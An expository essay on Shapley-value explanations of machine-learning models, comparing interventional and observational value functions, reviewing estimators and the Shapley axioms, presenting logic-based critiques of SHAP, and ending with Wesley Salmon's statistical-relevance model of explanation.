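The interventional results for f and k differ because of v(1). The interventional rule sets feature 1 to 1 and draws feature 2 from all cases, so half the time it runs k on (1, 0), where k returns 5. This makes v(1) the average of 1 and 5, which is 3, although k never returns more than 1 for a real case. Feature 1 then gets ½ × (3 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, and feature 2 gets ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 3) = −1. These add up to the gap of 0.5, so checking the total wouldn't reveal anything unusual. If the 4 in k were 400, the attributions would be 100.5 and −100, but the predictions for real cases would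 be the same.

The observational rule fills in feature 2 only from cases where feature 1 is 1, and feature 2 is also 1 in all of those cases. It never runs either model on (1, 0), so it gives both models the same attributions.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, describe the general pattern. If a few hidden variables produce many features, the features of real cases satisfy certain equations, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0 here. Adding a multiple of x₁ − x₂ to a model changes its formula but none of its predictions on real cases. For every model, there are therefore many others that make the same predictions on real cases. These models all have the same observational attributions, but their interventional attributions can differ.

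A defender of the interventional rule can reply that f and k are different programs. Suppose the features are readings from two thermometers that have always agreed. If the second one breaks and reads 0 when the first reads 1, f still returns 1 but k returns 5. The attribution of −1 reflects k's dependence on the second thermometer, which the observational attributions don't show. The observational attributions also give feature 2 a credit of 0.25 in f, even though f doesn't use that feature.

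A defender of the observational rule can point out that replacing f with k would not change anyone's prediction. If we want to know why a particular person got a 1, it is odd for the answer to depend on what the model would return for a person who can't exist.

Both points are sound, but the figures 1.5 and −1 aren't much help even to an engineer worried about a broken thermometer. She needs to know that k returns 5 at (1, 0), which she can find out by running k on that input. The attributions average this result with results from ordinary inputs. They give (1, 0) half the weight in v(1) only because feature 2 is 0 in half of all cases, and that proportion doesn't measure how often thermometers break. For the same reason, an audit that relies on interventional attributions can give a misleading picture of how a model treats real people.

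### How trained models behave outside their data

Someone invented k to make a point, and training might never produce anything like it. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch 2019, later revised with Siyu Zhou) examines how common kinds of model behave outside their training data, using two older tools. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when one feature takes a given value in every case. Neither is a Shapley value, but both use the same hybrids, and the height of a partial dependence plot is exactly the interventional v(S) for a coalition of one feature. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy means scoring pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

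In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so each feature's true importance was known. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. Only features 1 and 2 were correlated. Random forests (which average many decision trees), small neural networks and linear regressions were trained on 2,000 cases each. With no correlation, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three kinds of model. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5 for the forests and the networks, and often above feature 9 as well. The ranking was still correct for the linear regressions.

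A second simulation showed why. The outcome depended only on feature 1, which had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 2. Among the real cases, the forests had learned roughly the right pattern. Where one feature was high and the other low, there were almost no training cases, and the forests' predictions also changed with feature 2. A tree's splits sort each input into a final group, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf. An input far from the data may share a leaf with cases from the high end of the data in one tree and with cases from the low end in another. Neural networks had a different problem. A hundred networks trained on such data disagreed much more in the empty regions than near the data.

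The problem therefore arises only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. A linear regression also extrapolates, but its coefficients determine its output for every input. Most applications of SHAP involve flexible models and at least some correlation, so the same mechanism applies to them. The size of the errors may differ from that in permutation importance, which replaces one feature at a time, because Shapley values also replace larger groups.

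Hooker and Mentch recommended shuffling a feature only among similar cases, or retraining the model without it. On data about hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. But retraining shows whether other features can make up for the loss of temperature, and a forest may rely heavily on temperature even if they can. Mase and colleagues suggest that if shuffling a feature barely affects accuracy, the feature probably matters little, but that a large loss of accuracy may only mean that the model extrapolates badly.

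### Shapley values restricted to the data

Frye and colleagues tested Shapley values on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In each case, the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual cases, identified every outlier. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Observational explanations were wrong far less often.

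The isolation forest worked as intended, although they blame the result on the model's uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold. Mixing a case whose hidden value is 1 with one whose hidden value is 0 produces an input whose features are inconsistent with each other, which an outlier detector should flag. The interventional calculation, meant to explain an existing outlier, created new ones. This is a serious objection to using the calculation for outlier detection, but it is weak evidence about models that aren't meant to react to strange inputs.

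Another test used real data on abalone, a kind of sea snail. A neural network classified the animals as younger or older than the median age from physical measurements, including four weights and three lengths that were closely correlated. Frye and colleagues averaged the attributions over the data to divide the network's accuracy among the measurements. The interventional version gave one measurement a large negative share, as if the network would have done better without it. Frye and colleagues attribute such results to hybrids that get too much weight for how rarely they occur.

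Frye and colleagues also checked what observational attributions measure when a model predicts well. They used a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. They then trained another forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the averaged observational attributions for the original forest, so those attributions had in effect measured how useful each feature was for predicting LSD use. But the other forests were different models, so the agreement doesn't show how the original forest combined its inputs.

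### Using only observed cases

Mase and colleagues avoid hybrids. Their method, cohort Shapley, starts with all the cases in a data set and narrows them down to those that resemble the case being explained. The user decides what counts as similar for each feature, such as an age within five years. The value function v(S) is the average prediction among cases that are similar on every feature in S. A feature gets a large attribution if narrowing the group by that feature changes the average a lot. For f and k, the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so cohort Shapley gives each feature 0.25 under both models.

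The drawback of averaging only over inputs that can occur is that a feature the model ignores can receive credit. Mase and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ − 2x₂ with three features that are each 0 or 1. If all eight combinations are equally common, the attributions at (0, 0, 0) are −0.5, 1 and 0. If (1, 1, 0) can't occur and the other seven are equally common, they become about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The unused third feature gets credit because the average prediction is −3/7 over all seven combinations but −1/3 over those in which feature 3 is 0. When feature 3 is revealed first, the average therefore rises by 2/21. This happens in a third of the orders, and revealing it later changes nothing, so its attribution is 2/63.

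Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage when the unused feature is race. They applied cohort Shapley to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret and doesn't include race. Cohort Shapley needs only existing predictions, so they could use published scores for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. They attributed the scores to race, age, sex, prior arrests and whether the charge was a felony. For predicted risk, race received a positive attribution for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant.

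These attributions show that race carried information about the scores, but not that COMPAS used race or why the scores differed. Mase and colleagues also applied the method to the scores' errors, defined as the outcome (1 if the defendant was arrested again within two years, 0 if not) minus the prediction (1 for high risk, 0 for low). On average, race contributed −3.6 percentage points to this difference for Black defendants and +5.4 for White defendants. By this measure, the scores overstated the risk for Black defendants and understated it for White defendants. Mase and colleagues caution that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

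The method also depends on how the user defines similarity. A strict definition can leave very few cases once several features are known, while a loose one leaves cases that differ from the person being explained. With a loose definition, the attributions add up to the average prediction for this final group minus the baseline, which may not equal the person's own prediction minus the baseline. Mase and colleagues accept this dependence because people can inspect and dispute a stated definition of similarity more easily than a second complex model.

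### Is there a middle way?

One compromise, manifold-restricted interventional values, keeps the interventional rule but discards hybrids that couldn't occur. For f and k, the discarded hybrids are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both v(1) and v(2) would be 1, so each feature would get 0.25 under either model. This removes the extreme attributions for k, but it also gives credit to the feature that f ignores.

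The attributions can also depend on how improbable a combination must be before the method discards it. Suppose feature 2 matches feature 1 in only 90% of cases, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a probability of 5%. If the method discards combinations with a probability below 1%, it keeps both, and the attributions for f at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0. If it discards those below 10%, the attributions are 0.25 and 0.25. In practice nobody knows these probabilities. A combination missing from a sample may be impossible or just rare, and Mase and colleagues consider it "exceedingly difficult" to tell the difference from data.

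Tree SHAP, the fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, is a different kind of compromise. When the known features don't determine which leaf an input belongs in, the algorithm averages over the remaining possible leaves, giving more weight to those with more training cases. Mase and colleagues point out that Tree SHAP uses only observed values and gives no credit to features the model doesn't use. If features 1 and 2 are always equal, a tree needs to split on only one of them, and that feature gets the whole 0.5.

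But Tree SHAP doesn't compute the true average given the known features. If the tree splits on feature 1, knowing that feature 2 is 1 doesn't rule out either leaf, so v(2) is 0.5 instead of 1. In the study of LSD use, Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP's attributions were roughly similar to the interventional ones but gave more credit to the most predictive feature. They explain that trees tend to split on such features first and that Tree SHAP favours features used in early splits.

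### Estimating the observational values

Conditioning avoids impossible inputs only if the analyst can estimate how the unknown features vary given the known ones. One method is to average over matching training cases, but close matches are scarce, as they are for cohort Shapley. If the analyst loosens the definition of a match until every case counts, the result is the interventional average again. The number of estimates needed also grows quickly, from 254 for eight features to 16,382 for fourteen.

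Some methods learn the distribution of the features and generate values for the unknown ones. They still run the model on artificial inputs, so errors in the generated values can bring back the original problem. If a generator wrongly pairs x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 in 1% of draws, its estimate of v(1) for k is 1.04 instead of 1. If the 4 in k were 400, the estimate would be 5.

Other methods use regression to predict the model's output from only the known features in each coalition. These methods run the original model only on real cases, but they require training a separate regression for each coalition or one larger regression that covers them all.

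Olsen and colleagues measured the error in the attributions by simulating eight features from a known distribution, which let them calculate the true observational values. Treating the features as independent was among the more accurate methods when they were independent, but often the least accurate when they were strongly correlated. Compared with the other methods, it did better with 100 training cases than with 1,000, because 100 cases were too few for the others to learn how the features depended on each other.

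The true values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues instead scored each method by the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the method's estimate of v(S), over all coalitions and test cases. Even a perfect estimate of v(S) wouldn't score zero, because a few known features rarely determine the prediction. The score can therefore rank methods on one data set, but it doesn't show how close any method's estimates are to the true values.

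*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* adds a new kind of regression to this comparison, using TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN takes the training cases as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training, so the analyst can use it for every coalition in turn. The results table gives the lowest score from each group of methods, and lower is better.

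| Data set | Features treated as independent | Best earlier method | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, seven continuous features | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Diabetes | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Red wine | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The score in the first column measures how well the output is guessed from partial information. The observational v(S) is meant for that task, so the high score for abalone doesn't count against the interventional rule. The figure mainly shows how far apart the two definitions are when the features have an average correlation of 0.89.

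TabPFN improved on the best earlier method by about 3% on the abalone data and performed almost the same on the diabetes data. On the census data it came close to the best earlier method and was much faster. One version took about 11 hours, compared with 35 days, although the two methods ran on different kinds of processor.

TabPFN's score on the wine data is about 80% higher (worse) than the best earlier method's, although according to the paper's abstract it is only marginally worse where it isn't the best. Four of the six versions that handled each coalition separately scored between 0.142 and 0.145, hardly better than treating the features as independent. The wine model is a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and the best earlier method also used random forests. This fits the advice of Olsen and colleagues to choose a regression that resembles the model under study.

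Some estimators did worse than assuming independence. The neural-network estimator that Frye and colleagues had proposed scored 0.170 on the wine data and 0.085 on the census data, where its score was about twice that for independence. An analyst who chooses the observational rule to avoid impossible inputs can therefore still get poor estimates of it. Comparing estimators by this score would help her choose one, but she still wouldn't know how much error remains in the attributions.

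## What do the Shapley axioms guarantee, and what do they leave open?

Suppose an analyst has chosen a value function and knows v(S) exactly for every coalition. With ten features, she has 1,024 values and still needs a rule to turn them into ten attributions. She could credit each feature with what it adds when it is revealed first, or last, or in one fixed order. The usual argument for averaging over all orders is that no other rule satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, or axioms.

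### The four axioms

Game theorists call a set of players together with a value function a game. The axioms are simplest if we first subtract the baseline from every value, so that v(none) = 0. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state them in roughly this form:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all players).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount as each other to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
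- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the values of one game are the sums of the values of two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in those two.

The argument that only one rule satisfies all four axioms starts with an all-or-nothing game, in which one group earns a prize if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group add nothing, so they get zero. Members of the group are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency these shares add up to the prize. The first three axioms therefore leave only one way to divide the prize.

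Every other game is a sum of all-or-nothing games. Each player gets a prize equal to what that player earns alone. Each pair gets a prize, possibly negative, equal to what the pair earns minus its two members' prizes. Each larger group gets a prize equal to what it earns minus the prizes of all the smaller groups and individual players within it. Additivity then fixes each player's share in the whole game as the sum of that player's shares in the all-or-nothing games.

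For the model x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), subtracting the baseline gives v(1) = v(2) = 0.25 and v(both) = 0.75. Each feature contributes 0.25 on its own, and the pair together adds another 0.25. Each feature's Shapley value is its own contribution plus half of the joint one, or 0.375.

If we drop an axiom, other rules become possible. Crediting each feature with the change it makes when the features are added in one fixed order satisfies every axiom except symmetry, and gives them 0.25 and 0.5. Splitting the total equally among all the listed features satisfies every axiom except the null player axiom.

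In 1985, the economist Peyton Young found a different list of axioms for the Shapley value. As *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) explains, he kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with marginality, which requires that a player who adds the same amounts to the same coalitions in two games get the same share in both. The null player axiom follows, because a player who adds nothing must get the same share as in a game where every coalition earns zero, and in that game efficiency and symmetry give everyone zero.

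Young's condition also has a stronger form, called monotonicity. If a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, that player's share must be at least as large in the first game. Lundberg and Lee's "consistency" applies this condition to models. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution must not fall. Monotonicity is easier to defend than additivity because it doesn't require adding two games together.

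The four axioms also settle how to treat a model with several outputs, such as one that predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk from the same blood measurements. Biccari and colleagues prove that if the axioms apply directly to the whole list of outputs, the only permissible rule is to compute ordinary Shapley values for each output separately. The prize in an all-or-nothing game is then a list of numbers, and each member of the group gets an equal part of every number on it. Nothing can move from one output to another, so the attributions for age cannot take the metabolic prediction into account. Biccari and colleagues point out that joint attributions remain possible if one relaxes an axiom, for example by combining the outputs into one score first. Their theorem is no reason to think that separate attributions are more useful to a doctor.

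### A unique answer for each value function

The theorem takes the value function as given. In the earlier example of a model that ignores an unreliable copy of its input, the interventional and observational value functions define different games and give different attributions. Each pair of attributions is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its own game, so the axioms can't help the analyst choose between the games.

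Consistency can also mislead if read as a statement about the model. Take the linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 1, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Raising β₁ from 1 to 2 doubles the model's reliance on feature 1, whose value is above average. Feature 1's interventional attribution rises by 0.4, but its observational attribution falls by 0.05, because the expected value of x₁ given x₂ = 1 is 0.9, which is higher than its actual value of 0.4. Consistency still holds, because feature 1 now adds less than before when it is revealed second.

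The choice of value function also determines whether similar models get similar attributions. Biccari and colleagues prove that if two models' predictions differ by at most ε on every input that can occur, their observational attributions for any feature differ by at most 2ε. Interventional attributions satisfy the same four axioms but have no such limit. The two models in the previous section that agreed on every real case had very different interventional attributions.

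A classifier's attributions can depend even on how its classes are numbered. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that v(S) is an average, so the classes have to be numbers. If an analyst codes three kinds of flower as 0, 1 and 2 and later swaps two of the codes, the averages and attributions change, although the classifier sorts flowers as before. Analysts usually avoid this by attributing the predicted probability of one class, but then they have to choose the class.

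### From fair payments to explanations

When people divide money, efficiency ensures that the shares add up to the earnings, with no surplus or shortfall. Reasons for a prediction can fail to add up without causing either problem. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares many methods that explain a model by withholding features from it. Some of them return a set of important features instead of a number for each feature. These methods have counterparts of symmetry and the null player axiom, but apparently none of efficiency or additivity, and the axioms they satisfy are too weak to single out one method.

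The best argument for efficiency is that it makes the attributions answer a definite question: why did the model return f(x) instead of its average prediction? Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept this reading but doubt that people ask that question. The average may be a prediction the model never makes. The model x₁ × x₂, for example, returns only 0 or 1, but its average is 0.25. A rejected applicant is also more likely to wonder why she wasn't accepted than why her score differed from the average.

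Attributions that add up to the correct total also don't show a person what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose single feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets 2. Because there is only one feature, efficiency requires its attribution to be +2. She might try to raise x further because it is above average and has a large positive attribution, but 2 is the highest possible score, so any change in x would lower hers.

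Kumar and colleagues also argue that splitting a prediction among features conflicts with how people select explanations. They use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If all three conditions are independent and each holds half the time, the Shapley values for this beetle are 0.458 for the temperature and 0.083 for each mutation. The objection is therefore weaker than it looks, because the temperature ranks first here too. But a reader can't tell from 0.458 that the temperature was necessary, which is the reason people cite it.

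Symmetry is as reasonable for explanations as for payments if v is all we know about the features. It becomes doubtful if we also know that one feature causes the other, because an analyst may then want to credit only the cause, even when both features add the same amounts to every coalition. Some causal versions of the method therefore drop symmetry.

The null player axiom guarantees an attribution of zero to any feature that never changes v, but a feature that changes v a great deal can also get zero if its positive and negative contributions cancel. The critics of SHAP discussed below emphasize this.

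### Why should attributions add up across games?

Additivity has a clear meaning for payments. Someone who works on two separate projects should be paid the same total whether the accountant treats them separately or as one. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) offers a parallel for dividing a model's goodness of fit among its features, in which a feature's value on two pooled data sets should be the sum of its values on each. Additivity also simplifies computation, because software can compute attributions for a sum of decision trees one tree at a time.

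None of this shows that an explanation of a sum must be the sum of two explanations. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, which calls the additivity axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". *Feature Importance* (2023) objects that importance might well not be additive when features interact. But the axiom concerns adding games, not adding the effects of features within one game, so the Shapley values of the model x₁ × x₂ satisfy it even though the features interact. The better question is why anyone who wants to understand a single trained model should care how its attributions relate to those of other models.

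Kumar and colleagues answer part of this themselves. They point out that additivity rules out giving null players zero and splitting the rest equally among the other features. In a linear model, that split would give the same attribution to a feature with an enormous effect and one with a tiny effect.

For some models, Shapley values are no more informative than an equal split of the prediction among the features. If a model multiplies independent features whose averages are all zero, v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known, is zero unless S contains every feature. Each feature therefore gets an equal share. At (10, 0.5), the product of two such features is 5, and each gets 2.5. This is a defensible answer to "what would happen if one feature were average?", since the output would be 0 in either case. But it is a poor guide to smaller changes, because raising the second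 feature by 1 adds 10 to the output, while raising the first by 1 adds only 0.5.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that additivity can also produce bad rankings. They score a ranking by revealing the features from first to last and adding up v after every step, so a ranking scores well if the features that raise v come early. For three or more players, they divide all possible rankings into at least two groups. They then prove that, for any game and any of these groups, one can add a second game that leaves every Shapley value unchanged but puts the best ranking in that group. In one four-player example, the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each of two games but the worst possible for their sum.

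Any rule that reduces 1,024 values to ten must lose information. Additivity and proportional scaling make the loss more serious, because a game whose Shapley values are all zero can be multiplied by any number and added to another game without changing the second game's attributions. But the theorem allows any game, and Li and colleagues found their four-player example by random search, so we can't infer from either how often trained models lead to such games.

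Li and colleagues fitted a baseline plus one number per feature to the values of v, much as Kernel SHAP does, but penalised errors by powers other than the square. The resulting rules give up efficiency as well as additivity. They still give equal features equal shares, and a feature that adds a fixed amount to every coalition gets exactly that amount. The experiments compared these rules and one other nonlinear rule with eleven linear ones, including the Shapley value, on small tree models for twelve data sets. A nonlinear rule had the highest average score on ten of the data sets, beating the best linear rule by 0.3% to 40%, but no single rule was best on all twelve. This is a good reason to try other rules when the only goal is to decide which features to reveal first. It is less relevant to attributions as shares of a prediction, where the sizes matter as well as the order.

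### Which features count as players?

The axioms also take the list of players as given. Suppose the data for the model x₁ × x₂ contain the second feature twice, for example as monthly and yearly income. Once one copy is known, the other adds no information. Under the observational rule, v is therefore still 0.25 when nothing is known, 0.5 when only feature 1 or only copies of feature 2 are known, and 1 when feature 1 and at least one copy are known.

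Feature 1 comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds 0.25. In the other two thirds, at least one copy comes before it, and it adds 0.5. Its attribution is therefore ⅓ × 0.25 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.417, up from 0.375, although neither the predictions nor the information in the data has changed. Each copy gets 0.167, so their total falls from 0.375 to 0.333. With nine copies, feature 1 would get 0.475. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula and point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures because only one listed a stand-in for a protected characteristic.

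The interventional rule avoids this only for some models. The table gives the attributions at (1, 1, 1) for three models that make identical predictions whenever the copies agree.

| Value function and model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, no copy listed | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| Observational, any of the three models | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Interventional, x₁ × x₂ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
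| Interventional, x₁ × (x₂ + copy)/2 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Interventional, x₁ × x₂ × copy | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

In the last row, feature 1 loses credit when the model uses the copy. The interventional rule computes these figures by running the model on inputs where the two copies disagree, and the product is 0 on those inputs.

An analyst can treat the two copies as one player, which restores 0.375 for each side. Exact copies are easy to spot, but it is harder to decide whether to group an applicant's income with her savings, or whether to group the twelve columns that record the month of a transaction. Each choice defines a game with its own unique Shapley values.

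In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) turn this complaint into an axiom. As one feature becomes an exact copy of another, explaining the model with both and then deleting the copy's number should give the same result as explaining it with only one. Observational Shapley values violate this axiom, since in the example deleting the copy's number leaves 0.417 and 0.167 instead of 0.375 and 0.375. The paper's three other axioms concern small changes to the input, the model and the data distribution.

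Their theorems rely on restrictive assumptions. The theorem about copies shows that a method's reliability score approaches its maximum as the copy becomes exact, but it assumes that the explanations with and without the copy already converge, which is nearly the conclusion. Another theorem limits how much explanations can change when the input changes slightly. It assumes that the model and the explanation are both continuous, which excludes decision trees.

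Sengupta and colleagues also measured reliability on brain recordings, motion-sensor data and electricity demand, using a version of SHAP for neural networks. On their scale, where 0 means no change, the explanations shifted by 0.76 to 0.98 when they added redundant features. These figures need some caution because the same table reports a negative shift for SHAP after retraining, which is impossible for a measure of distance. A method can also be reliable without explaining anything. As they acknowledge, a method that returns the same numbers for every input gets a perfect score.

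### Choosing features for a model

Analysts often use Shapley values to decide which features to keep. In that case, v(S) is usually the accuracy of a model that uses only the features in S. The null player axiom gives zero to a feature if adding it never changes that accuracy, but the axiom does not guarantee that the highest-ranked features work well together.

Suppose features A and B are exact copies. A model that uses either or both scores 60 points, a third feature C scores 15 on its own, and adding C to A, B or both brings the score to 75. The Shapley values are 30 for A, 30 for B and 15 for C, which add up to 75 as efficiency requires. An analyst who can use only two features and picks the two with the highest values gets A and B, which score 60, while C with either of them would score 75.

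The average over coalitions causes the problem. B gets credit for what it would add to models without A, even though the analyst doesn't intend to use those models once she has chosen A. *Feature Importance* asks why axioms about the importance of a feature in a statistical model should refer to every smaller model. In a game with people, smaller coalitions matter because members could threaten to leave and form them, which gives them a claim to be paid accordingly, but features can't make that threat. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values can assign importance to irrelevant variables, which makes them risky for scientists trying to find out what affects an outcome.

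### A relevant feature with an attribution of zero

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues have made a more sweeping criticism since 2023, starting from a definition of explanation from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

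For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the only minimal sufficient set contains both features. At (1, 0), feature 2 alone guarantees the prediction of 0, so feature 1 is irrelevant, but its attribution is +0.125.

Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the attributions reverse the roles of the two features. Each feature is 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, so the observational and interventional rules agree. The model returns these values:

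| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the last one. Fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, and fixing feature 2 alone doesn't, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. The values of v are 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known, 1.25 with feature 2 known and 1 with both known. Feature 1 adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets all the credit, an attribution of 0.25, even though it is irrelevant.

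In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) show that the irrelevant feature's score can be any size. If the first two outputs are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, feature 1 always gets 0 and feature 2 gets α. The problem does not depend on yes-or-no features either. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases with models whose output changes continuously with the input, though this requires deciding how small a change in the output counts as no change.

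*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. It doesn't establish how common such functions are, and the critics built their examples to show the problem. These limits weaken their practical claim more than their theoretical one. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in the many publications that used SHAP, but an existence proof can't show how many of those findings are wrong.

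One defence is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Someone who learns only that feature 2 is 1 should raise her forecast from 0.75 to 1.25, and the feature's attribution of 0.25 reflects that. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that such scores would still mislead their users, and that proponents had claimed more for the method. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Feature 2 has no influence on this prediction in the critics' sense, since changing it leaves the output at 1.

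The promise holds only if "influence" means changing v for some coalition, and few users would read it that way. The defence therefore works for a forecaster with partial information, but not for someone who knows the whole input and wants to know what made the model return 1. Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who defend SHAP by citing its record in published science, and reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour.

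### A different value function

At first the critics blamed the use of Shapley values as such. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the approach fundamentally flawed and suggests that the formula counts coalitions it should leave out. They later decided that the fault lay in the value function, and that Shapley's formula could stay. Their replacement, which both Marques-Silva and colleagues and Létoffé and colleagues use, is

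v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, v is 1 for every coalition that contains feature 1, so feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel. A feature therefore gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Renumbering the classes has no effect, because v depends only on whether the prediction stays the same.

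These scores satisfy all four axioms, as SHAP's do, but they add up to 1 instead of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. They are never negative, so they can't show that a feature lowered a prediction. They also have the same problem with impossible inputs, because a set of features counts as sufficient only if the prediction holds for every combination of the other features' values, including combinations that never occur.

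Checking every combination is feasible for decision trees and some other models, but not for complex ones. For those, Létoffé and colleagues use nuSHAP, which checks only a sample of inputs. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has the applicant's exact income, her income counts as sufficient by itself, because the sample contains no counterexample. If all her values are unique, every feature gets an equal share, as with observational averages computed directly from data.

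Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation, but their results vary more than that suggests. The average overlap was 0 for images of handwritten digits and 0.05 for one tabular data set, but 0.70 for another and 0.84 for the iris data set. Low overlap shows that the two tools measure different things, but it can't show which explanation is better unless one already accepts relevance as the standard.

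The new scores also discard some of the information in the logical definition. For example, one model might return 1 only if both features are 1, while another returns 1 if either of them is. At (1, 1), the first model has one minimal sufficient set, containing both features, and the second has two, containing one feature each. The new scores are ½ and ½ for both models, so someone who wants to know whether the prediction required both features or only one has to look at the sets themselves.

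## What was Salmon's statistical-relevance model of explanation, and why did he give it up?

In the logical sense, a feature is relevant if it helps to guarantee a prediction. But much of science deals with facts that only make an outcome more or less likely. In 1970, and again in a 1971 book, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that we explain an event by listing the facts that change its probability, an idea that resembles the observational value function. He later decided that changes in probability explain nothing on their own.

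### Irrelevant facts in valid arguments

Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* responded to Carl Hempel, whose account had dominated the subject since he and Paul Oppenheim published it in 1948. Hempel took an explanation to be an argument. Its premises include at least one general law and some particular facts, and its conclusion is the event to be explained. For example, a crystal turned a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. If the law is only statistical, the premises must make the conclusion highly probable. Either way, someone who knew the premises in advance would have expected the event.

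Salmon's best-known counterexample is a man, John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so the outcome follows from true premises, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Henry Kyburg had suggested a similar case, in which table salt dissolves in water after someone casts a dissolving spell on it. Statistical arguments have the same fault. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but almost all would clear up that quickly anyway.

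Adding a true premise to a valid argument leaves it valid, but adding an irrelevant fact to an explanation can make it nonsensical. Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*.

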